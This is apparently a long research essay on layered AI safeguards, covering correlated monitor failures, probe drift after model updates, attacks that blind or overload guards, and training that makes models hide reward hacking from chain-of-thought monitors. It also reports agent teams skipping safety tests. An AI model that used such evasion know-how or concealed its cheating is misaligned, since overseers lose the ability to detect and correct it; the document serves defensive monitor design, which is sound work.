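Suppose the base model and the monitor each fail on 10 percent of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both fail on 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, of attacks. This is the usual argument for defence in depth, which means protecting a system with several layers in case some fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the chance that every layer fails is one in ten billion, as long as the failures are independent.

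To see what happens when they aren't, let *A* be 1 if an attack beats the model and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B* be the same for the monitor. Their averages are the two failure rates, *p* and *q*. The product *A* × *B* is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the rate of joint failure. The covariance of *A* and *B* is, by definition, that average minus *p* × *q*. The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for variables that are always 0 or 1 are √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Rearranging gives

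both fail = *p* × *q* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

With *p* and *q* at 10 percent and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent.

| Correlation | Both fail | Share of the model's failures that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the same formula to language model safeguards and notes that correlation shrinks the gain from a second safeguard "without removing it". The monitor adds nothing only if it misses every attack that the model misses. A monitor designed to catch what the model misses could even do better than one that fails independently of the model. In this example, a correlation of about −0.11 would mean the two never fail together.

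### Why two checks miss the same cases

The model's and the monitor's failures can be correlated even if the two have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose 20 of every 100 attacks are hard, and the model and the monitor each miss half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each misses 10 percent of all attacks. If they fail independently on the hard attacks, a quarter of those get past both. That is 5 percent of all attacks, and the correlation between their failures is 0.44.

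Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and found that, among the six that weren't guard models, the kinds of harmful request that got past one tended to get past the others too. Most of this association (71 percent) disappeared once they accounted for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard. Attackers could use different wording against each safeguard, so the result doesn't show how often a single prompt would get past two of them.

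In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) gave different monitors the same 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a monitor should block. The monitors were four guard models and a set of 174 rules that look for fixed patterns in an action's text. The table shows how often two typical pairs of monitors missed an action that they should have blocked.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
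|---|---|---|---|
| Two guard models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a guard model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula above, the two guard models have a correlation of about 0.43. Yang expresses the same result as a number of independent layers, ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*), where *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two guard models are worth ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or 1.3 layers. Adding a guard model from another company didn't help much. If an action sent to a person counts as a miss, every pair of guard models was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus a guard model were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

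An independent second check is only useful if it is also accurate. The rules missed about 6 percent of bad actions in two of Yang's three collections but 53 percent in the third, which covered cloud services the rules weren't written for. Adding rules for cloud services made the rules more accurate on their own, but every panel of three guard models already caught all the additional bad actions they detected. A developer therefore can't choose a second check by its accuracy alone.

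Yang compared monitors with one another, not with the agent they monitor. When the agent and its guard are both language models, the result for two guard models is probably the better guide to whether they fail together. A probe is a different kind of component, but its readings may not be independent of the model's behaviour either. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* that models can report and control some of their own activations.

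None of Yang's actions came from an attacker adapting to the monitors. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then concentrate on fooling the guard model. A low correlation on a fixed set of attacks therefore doesn't mean that an attacker will have trouble finding one that gets past both.

### Detecting an attack is about as hard as resisting it

There is a limit to how far a monitor can make up for a fragile base model, even though noticing that something is wrong with an input seems easier than answering it correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input, like a base model with a monitor that can make it abstain.

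A detector is robust on a photo, up to distance *ε*, if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. According to the theorem, if a detector fails this test on a share *β* of photos, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and fails on at most the same share when alterations stay within *ε*/2. This classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered photos.

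The construction is simple. The classifier runs the detector on the photo it receives. If the detector accepts the photo, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches for any image within *ε*/2 of the photo that the detector does accept, and uses the label of that image. If the detector is robust on the original photo, the answer is right for three reasons:

1. The search always finds something, because the original photo is within *ε*/2 and the detector accepts it.
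2. Whatever it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original.
3. Within that distance, the detector gives the correct label to everything it accepts.

A second theorem proves the converse, turning a classifier that is robust up to *ε*/2 into a detector that is robust up to *ε*. In principle, therefore, being able to reject inputs only doubles the size of the alterations a system can handle.

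But nobody could use the new classifier in practice, because with a neural network, searching every image within a given distance would take too much computing time. An efficient detector might therefore exist even if an equally efficient classifier doesn't. Tramèr doesn't claim to have settled the question, but he replies that the construction needs no extra training data. A lack of data, he says, seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

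The theorem is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any yet built. One detector supposedly handled 75 percent of images when alterations stayed within a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy at 1.45, where the best real one reached 30 percent. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors with stronger attacks.

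The theorem applies to attacks that stay within a set distance of a normal input. Instructions planted on a web page can be as long and as strange as the attacker likes, so the theorem doesn't show how hard they are to detect. It is still a good reason to doubt any monitor that seems to have solved a problem still unsolved for base models.

### When a model's check of its own answers is informative

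Dependence should be strongest when the same network gives an answer and then checks it. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, Phalod asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as a confidence score. The table compares this score's AUROC with the AUROC of a simpler score based on the average probability of the answer's tokens. One set of questions requires difficult reasoning, and the other tests common misconceptions.

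| Model | Questions | Simple score | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B | Misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Misconceptions | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Misconceptions | 0.562 | 0.363 |

Qwen-7B's self-check was very informative on the reasoning questions. TinyLlama's was worse than chance on the misconception questions, so the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones. One plausible explanation is that checking an answer can catch a reasoning error, but a model that has learned a false belief will use it both to answer the question and to check the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's self-check also did worse than the simple score on the reasoning questions.

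The wording of the check also mattered. For one small Qwen model, a different prompt raised the AUROC on misconceptions from 0.548 to 0.620. Another score that takes little compute, based on the total probability of the answer instead of the average, was often better than the self-check on those questions. These tests had no attacker, so they measure only how much a model's ordinary mistakes carry over into its checks.

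### How many refusals come from the guard

Companies often report how many harmful requests a guarded model refuses, but the model would have refused some of them without the guard. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the guard's blocks from the model's own refusals. When a guard blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the model's reply, so researchers can count these messages exactly. A second model identifies the refusals that the base model wrote itself.

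In tests with disguised harmful requests, one guard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the base models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41 to 45 percent of the refusals. Its share was zero when the requests arrived in a form that the guard couldn't read. Its share rose to 99 percent when the researchers showed the guard the plain request behind each disguise, which no guard in real use would see. Zhang and colleagues found that several published testing tools can give guards this advantage without the tester noticing.

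The total number of refusals can hide a guard's complete failure. In one comparison, a system with one guard refused all 100 harmful requests, and the guard was responsible for 99 of those refusals. A system with a different guard refused 91, but that guard was responsible for none of them.

A guard's share of refusals still doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. Suppose a model would refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests on its own, and a guard blocks the same 90 first. The guard's share is 100 percent, but it has prevented no harm. Measuring the benefit requires testing the model without the guard too. On a model that answered many of the requests, one of the guards cut the attack success rate from 60 percent to 2 percent. On a model that refused more requests, only 6 percent of attacks succeeded without a guard, so the same guard had few left to prevent.

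### Why more guards can mean less security

So far, a second check has at worst been useless, but Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra protection can do harm. He gave three reasons why plans to hire more guards for American nuclear facilities after the September 11, 2001, attacks might backfire.

In a common-mode error, a single fault defeats all the safeguards at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures do this. If each engine also had a 10 percent chance of failing, a made-up figure far above the real one, the plane would crash 10 percent of the time with one engine, 8.2 percent with two and 11.5 percent with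 three. The equivalent of the engine fire at a nuclear site is a guard who is working with the terrorists, and in AI it is a monitor like the malicious version of Guardrails AI, which attacked the machines of the people who installed it.

Sagan's second reason is shirking. People are less careful when they believe someone else will catch a problem, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) suggests that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but apparently nobody noticed that some switches were upside down.

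The third is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a system seems safer. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. Managers at the company that made the booster rocket first supported delaying the launch, then changed their minds when an official reminded them that each joint had a backup O-ring, which the cold had also weakened.

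Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another but questioned the size of the effect. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn found it more plausible that each new guard would multiply everyone's effectiveness by a number such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the chance of stopping an attack under each assumption, if attackers must get past every guard.

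| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first model, adding a third guard slightly weakens security and six guards are useless, whereas in the last model six guards are almost perfect. Bunn knew of no public data that could show which model was closer to the truth, so he proposed measuring how guards perform in exercises with mock attackers. He also pointed out that a larger force can guard against traitors by never leaving one person alone with anything critical.

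*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation and reported support for two of them. Common-mode error reduced security as managers hired more guards than they could supervise, which made it easier for terrorists to infiltrate. Shirking wasted money and made the infiltration problem worse, but didn't reduce security by itself. Overcompensation didn't either, although it gave the system more risky facilities to protect, which made it more vulnerable to infiltrators.

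The result for shirking depends on an assumption that resembles Bunn's. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan set each guard's effectiveness at no less than 55 percent, however many guards there were, so hiring enough of them could always make up for the shirking. If effectiveness could fall to zero, as in Sagan's model, shirking alone might make security worse. The simulation's more useful finding is that hiring worked when managers also improved supervision.

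### Teams of agents that check less

Teams of AI agents can show a similar pattern, even though they have no wages or boredom to make them shirk. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

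The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 for two weaker models. In the transcripts, Mythos Preview's teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it.

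Across all five models, a single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than a team's. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the gap was 3.9 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the original gap. Teams also did worse on a second task, building a news recommender, but the behaviours explained that gap consistently for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so more capable models don't always have bigger gaps.

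Adding monitors didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. None of these changes consistently brought teams up to the level of a single agent. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

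This is diffusion of responsibility, but it isn't quite Sagan's shirking. The programmers were each told to write one part, and they mostly did. The experiment doesn't show that an agent becomes careless because it knows a monitor will check its work. The adjustment is also only statistical, and all the models came from Anthropic. The failed reviews are still a warning to developers who add a guard that checks each action separately, because a series of acceptable actions can add up to a harmful result.

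### When a weak monitor makes things worse

A monitor is less worthwhile if it tends to fail when the model does, but this doesn't refute the veto argument. If their failures have a correlation of 1, the company has wasted its money on the monitor, but its users are no less safe from harmful outputs, as long as the monitor can only block and nothing else changes. Sagan's common-mode error is an exception only when the monitor can do more than block, as malicious software can.

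Overcompensation is different because it changes the other safeguards around the monitor. Suppose a person approves an agent's actions and catches 80 percent of the attacks that beat the model. The company then adds a monitor and considers dropping the approvals. The table uses the earlier failure rates of 10 percent and assumes the person's mistakes are independent of the model's and the monitor's.

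| Arrangement | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Model and person | 2% |
| Model and independent monitor | 1% |
| Model and monitor with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Model, person and monitor with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.1% |

Replacing the person with an independent monitor halves the number of successful attacks, but replacing them with one that tends to fail when the model does nearly triples it. Adding that correlated monitor would still have reduced successful attacks if the company had kept the person's approvals. Replacing the person increases successful attacks at any correlation above about 0.11, well below the correlation Yang measured between two guard models.

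But people who approve actions all day may catch far fewer than 80 percent of attacks. If a tired reviewer catches only 40 percent, 6 percent of attacks succeed under the old arrangement, and even the correlated monitor is slightly better. When Anthropic let a classifier take over approvals in Claude Code, users could therefore have become safer or less safe, depending on how carefully they had been reading the requests.

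The same arithmetic limits how much more work a company can safely give an agent. An independent monitor cuts successful attacks from 10 percent to 1 percent, so the agent could face ten times as many attacks before the total rose above its original level. If the monitor's failures and the model's had a correlation of 0.5, the agent could face only 1.8 times as many.

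## Monitors that stop working when the model changes

A company's measurements of how often its monitor fails, alone or together with the model, apply to one version of the model, which the company may replace within months. An update can change what a probe blocks, sometimes drastically. The veto argument still holds after an update, because a probe that can only block adds nothing to what the new model might write. Training the model on the monitor's verdicts challenges the argument more directly, because developers then change the base model as well as adding a monitor.

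### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Developers fit a probe to one version of a model. They use that version's activations to choose the probe weights that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then run other harmless prompts through the same version and set the threshold so that, for example, 1 percent of them score above it. If a new version produces different activations for the same prompts, the probe gives them different scores, and the share of harmless prompts above the threshold can be far from 1 percent.

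Testing a probe by its AUROC can miss this problem, because AUROC measures only how reliably the probe scores harmful prompts above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold.

Suppose harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful prompts have a mean score of 3, with both sets of scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of the harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if an update changes every score in the same way and the developer keeps the same threshold.

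| Effect of the update | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Every score grows by 30 percent | 0.983 | 3.7% | 89% |

The company would probably hear about the second case, because the probe flags nine times as many harmless requests. The third case is harder to notice. The probe misses most harmful prompts, but false alarms almost disappear, so users have nothing to complain about. Moving the threshold would fix all three cases.

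### When the ranking changes too

Real updates don't always preserve the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then ran the same probes on updated versions. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2 percent of tests. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, it fell that much in 43 to 54 percent of tests, depending on the method.

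Probes for private information had a drop of this size in 57 percent of tests across all the updates, compared with 8 percent for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, so the models still contained the information in a form that the old probes couldn't detect. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones.

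### Eighteen tests of frozen probes

Duan didn't report the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured it for 16 public updates to open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained each probe on labelled prompts, set its threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with its updated version without changing the probe or the threshold. They repeated the test with a second dataset for two of the updates, making 18 tests in all.

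The first nine tests mostly covered updates that turn a raw pretrained model into a chat assistant, and the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The other nine tests covered new versions of chat models and later stages of their training. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The table gives five of the 18 results.

| Update | Change in false positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
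|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to its chat version | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B to its chat version | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to its chat version | × 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, Mistral 7B's false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 tests, so a company that checked only AUROC would have approved all the updates.

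In all ten tests where false positives at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The usual damage was therefore to availability. Even without an attacker, the monitor blocked harmless requests that the base model alone would not have blocked. The probe became much more permissive in only one case, shown in the last row of the table, which is too little evidence to say how often that happens.

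The two groups of tests also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the difference between their results doesn't show that turning a pretrained model into an assistant is the riskier kind of update. Such details can change the results a lot. In the second group, the probes normally averaged the activations over the user's message. When Shire and Kim read the activations from the last token instead, neither of the two rates that had doubled did so again, and one fell by at least half.

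A smaller experiment suggests that safety training can disrupt safety probes more than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on either general instructions or safety examples. After 25 steps of general training, the false positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 on average across the model's layers, compared with about 10 after 25 steps of safety training. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once, so the exact factors may not replicate.

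It is unclear why Duan found so much more damage to the ranking. Duan tested several layers of each model, while the 18 tests used only the layer where each probe had worked best. But when Shire and Kim also tested other layers, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or dropped below 0.70 in only 2 of 156 tests. The two studies also used different models, data and fine-tuning methods. A cautious developer would check both the ranking and the false positive rate.

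### What the researchers predicted

Shire and Kim recorded 107 predictions in their own code repository, nearly always before they had the results. Sixty-nine held, 24 failed, eight were refuted or unsupported, and six had no clear verdict. This slightly overstates their success, since 17 of the 69 were mathematical identities or routine checks. The predictions did not include the counts of doubled and halved rates.

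Their most useful successful prediction was about the cause of the drift. They proposed that an update mainly changes the mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. If the mean goes from *μ*₀ to *μ*₁ and the standard deviation from *σ*₀ to *σ*₁, then an old score *s* becomes

new score = *μ*₁ + (*s* − *μ*₀) × *σ*₁/*σ*₀

In the second group of updates, this formula gave the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests across several layers. Accounting for the mean alone was that accurate in 46. The formula was less reliable in the tests that mattered more, succeeding in 17 of the 22 where the rate had changed noticeably. It can explain a change only after the update, because it needs scores from the updated model.

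Shire and Kim predicted that longer fine-tuning would cause more drift, but the drift was largest after the shortest training they tried. They judged that at least 16 of their 24 failed predictions had overestimated an effect.

As a quick check based on the same idea, a developer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimate the false positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. Across the 156 tests, this check caught 92 percent of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and it raised false alarms in about 10 percent of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 2 percent. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the old threshold worked about as well as the estimate.

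The mapping that Duan used to repair probes is not enough here. With one way of fitting the map, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests of the first group, and with another it was still that far off in six. Setting a new threshold with 1,000 stored harmless prompts worked much better, bringing the average rate to within 2 percent of the target in all nine tests without new labels. But this doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For Mistral 7B, the probe caught 35.1 percent of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 39.6 percent before the update.

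### Tampering with the repair

The repair makes the stored prompts a target. When Shire and Kim corrupted ten of the 1,000 prompts, the probe with its new threshold caught only 0.6 to 1.7 percent of harmful prompts. Corrupting five prompts lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine tests. A few corrupted prompts can have this effect because a threshold that flags 1 percent of 1,000 prompts depends on only about ten of them.

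Recalibrating on live traffic instead of stored prompts has a different weakness. One method sets the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. When harmful requests rose from 1 to 5 percent of traffic around the time of the update, the method corrected for the increase as if it were drift and raised the threshold too far, and detection fell to 21 to 32 percent. A wave of misuse could therefore weaken the probe even if the people misusing the model knew nothing about the recalibration.

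An attacker might also tamper with the update. Shire and Kim tested whether someone who controls an update could make a probe miss one category of harmful prompts without being caught by either the AUROC check or the estimate of the false positive rate. They tried this on three categories and, at the stronger of two settings, trained five altered models for each. In one category, the probe's detection rate fell by at least 10 percentage points on three of the five models, and those three passed both checks. This refuted the researchers' prediction that no single attacker could evade both.

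The result was close. To count as a success, an altered model also had to score within the normal range on a general science test. The three successful models cleared the minimum by one to four questions out of 2,376, and a second category would also have counted if one more model had answered a few more questions correctly.

Testing the probe on known harmful prompts worked better than either check. Shire and Kim set aside 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category and compared how many the probe caught before and after the update. The comparison identified all eight models, across the three categories, that had blinded the probe at the stronger setting. It works because it directly measures how many harmful prompts the probe catches, whereas the estimate uses only harmless prompts and AUROC averages over every category.

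However, the comparison is biased towards the test cases. The researchers designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and none of the altered models came from an attacker trying to evade it. Because they also set its sensitivity to avoid false alarms on ordinary updates, the absence of false alarms is not a finding. The test cases can protect only the categories they cover, and only while they stay secret.

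Blinding a probe usually does not create a new exposure. Harmful prompts reach the base model as they would with no probe, and someone who controls a model's weights can do worse things than hide from a monitor. The danger is that the company still believes it has the protection it measured, and may have relaxed other safeguards because of it. Under the formal definition by Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, the update process is a channel into the system and the recalibration prompts are data items. Both belong to the monitor's attack surface if an outsider can influence them.

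### Training a model on the monitor's verdicts

An update can also make a monitor less informative when developers reward the model for satisfying it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, reading the reasoning of the stronger model o3-mini, could detect such cheating far better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. The paper also reports that a little training that penalised models for reasoning the monitor flagged was helpful, but too much led them to hide their intentions and continue cheating.

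Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to the report's figures, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

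To see how misleading this could be, suppose the model hacked 200 of 1,000 tasks at the start and the 26 percent increase is in the number of hacks.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 200 | 252 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 178 | 160 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 22 | 92 |
| Tasks with clean-looking reasoning that contain a hack | 2.7% | 10.9% |

A developer who counted the mentions would conclude that hacking had fallen by a tenth, when it had actually risen by a quarter. Clean-looking reasoning would also be much weaker evidence that a solution was honest.

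In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

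Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, explain why this happens. One part of the reward depends on the model's final output and another on the text of its reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing a set of tests earns 1 point, that an honest attempt passes 40 percent of the time, and that cheating always passes. If the monitor subtracts 0.7 points for reasoning that mentions cheating, the average rewards are:

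- 0.4 for an honest attempt
- 0.3 for cheating openly
- 1 for cheating without mentioning it

Training favours the third option, silent cheating, and a bigger penalty wouldn't change that because the penalty never applies to it. Without a penalty, open and silent cheating both earn 1 point, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating.

By the same argument, some rewards on the text should be harmless. A model rewarded for writing in capital letters, for example, can still describe its cheating in capitals. Kaufmann and colleagues expect trouble only when the text that earns the most reward can't describe the computation that earns the most reward. They tested this in two settings, one where a model inserts a hidden flaw into code and one where it keeps track of coin flips. The model's reasoning became unreliable for monitoring only when the two rewards conflicted. Training with conflicting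 rewards was also harder, because models tend to reason openly. This difficulty may be why some earlier experiments found no hiding.

The first assumption of the veto argument fails in such cases because the monitor helped shape the model it watches. As a result, the model gives some harmful answers that the monitor can't recognise, even when nobody attacks the system.

*CoT Monitoring* proposes that developers keep a model's reasoning informative by accepting a "monitorability tax", which means giving up some of the improvement they could get from training on that reasoning. This may not be enough, because *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* reports that training against a monitor that sees only a model's outputs can also make its reasoning less informative. In two of the three settings tested, two countermeasures made the reasoning easier to monitor without reducing task performance.

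## Design principles for monitors that may be attacked

Software engineers have long had to build protection mechanisms that can themselves fail. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published eight design principles for such mechanisms in 1975. At the time, testers had broken into every general-purpose system they had seriously tried, and nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws. The principles were rules of thumb from experience, and universities still teach them. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, gave computer security students the original text. Three of them are a good starting point for monitors:

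- **Economy of mechanism** means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use doesn't reveal a flaw that lets someone in, so reviewers have to find it by reading the code, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.
- **Fail-safe defaults** means refusing everything except what a rule permits, instead of allowing everything except what a rule forbids.
- **Least privilege** means giving each program only the powers it needs for its job.

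Most guard models break the second rule, because they look for signs of harm and allow whatever they don't recognise. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that this is dangerous because a mistake in a list of forbidden actions allows something harmful, and perhaps nobody notices, whereas a mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something harmless, and someone soon complains.

Under these principles, a mistaken refusal counts as safe because people detect it quickly. That is true of accidents, but an attacker may want the system to refuse. The principles therefore need additions before they suit a monitor that someone may be trying to trigger.

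### Keep the monitor small

A monitor's own software can let attackers in, as the malicious release of Guardrails AI did. Economy of mechanism suggests using few packages, keeping the monitor on an internal interface that only the planner can call, and giving it no passwords or network access it doesn't need. LiteLLM's guardrail feature instead let administrators write guardrails as programs. If the feature had only been able to compare values, an attacker would have had no code to run.

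Waiting before installing updates also helps. A company that waited a day would have avoided the bad Guardrails AI release. But waiting also delays security fixes by a day.

A small monitor can be effective, as Google's probes showed. But a probe can detect only what its developers trained it to detect, and some judgments need a model that can read a whole conversation.

### Let it block and do nothing else

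Least privilege leads to the most valuable rule for monitors. A monitor may block an action, but it may not approve one that other rules forbid, rewrite it, or act on its own. An action then goes ahead only if

the permissions allow it AND the monitor doesn't object

If the monitor can also authorise actions, an attack has to get past only the permissions or the monitor, instead of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the permissions wrongly allow 20 percent of attacks, the monitor wrongly allows 10 percent, and their mistakes are independent. Then 2 percent of attacks get through when both must approve an action, and 28 percent get through when either can.

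| | Monitor works normally | Attacker controls the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions AND monitor | 2% of attacks succeed | 20% |
| Permissions OR monitor | 28% | 100% |

Saltzer and Schroeder call the AND arrangement separation of privilege and compare it to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys.

The rule's drawbacks are that it excludes monitors that redirect a request to another model, and that people must keep approving every action the permissions reserve for them, which causes fatigue. Claude Code's auto mode breaks the rule to avoid that fatigue. A compromise would be to let a monitor approve only actions that are easy to undo.

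Even a monitor's power to block should be narrow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends cutting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. This would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but an attacker who can make an uncompromised agent look suspicious could use the same mechanism to disable it. A false alarm does less harm if the monitor stops one action instead of suspending an agent or an account, and if any suspension ends after a few minutes instead of lasting until somebody notices.

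### Give it data that can't carry instructions

A monitor that reads a web page is exposed to whatever strangers have written there. The strongest protection is to keep that text away from it. Ordinary software can instead pass the monitor a few fields, such as the type of action, the site, the item and the price. A price field that accepts only numbers can't contain an argument. Product names are harder to restrict because they have to allow words, but a length limit leaves little room for persuasion.

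Chrome's critic and Claude Code's classifier both follow a version of this rule. The agencies' guidance also suggests an instruction hierarchy, which tells a model whose text takes priority. That is weaker protection, because the model still processes the untrusted text. *From Shield to Target* describes an attack in which planted text made the guard do its assigned job at enormous length, without overriding any of its instructions.

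One of that paper's results supports restricting what the guard reads. In its multi-agent tests, text planted in a tool's output made the guard write 9.7 times as much on average, compared with 1.6 times for text planted in the user's instructions. The paper concludes that the places closest to outside data are the most vulnerable.

A guard that receives only a product's name and price lacks context, so it will miss small print saying that a T-shirt comes with a monthly subscription. Strangers also keep some indirect influence, because the planner reads the page before it proposes anything.

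### Limit its work and plan for a missing verdict

If a guard's output has no length limit, an attacker can delay the agent for as long as they can keep the guard writing. Developers can prevent this by using a probe or training the guard to give a short verdict, and by limiting the time and computation spent on checking each action. The limit should cover all the checks on an action together, because the same planted text can enter every check, as it does in ShieldAgent, which checks each action three times.

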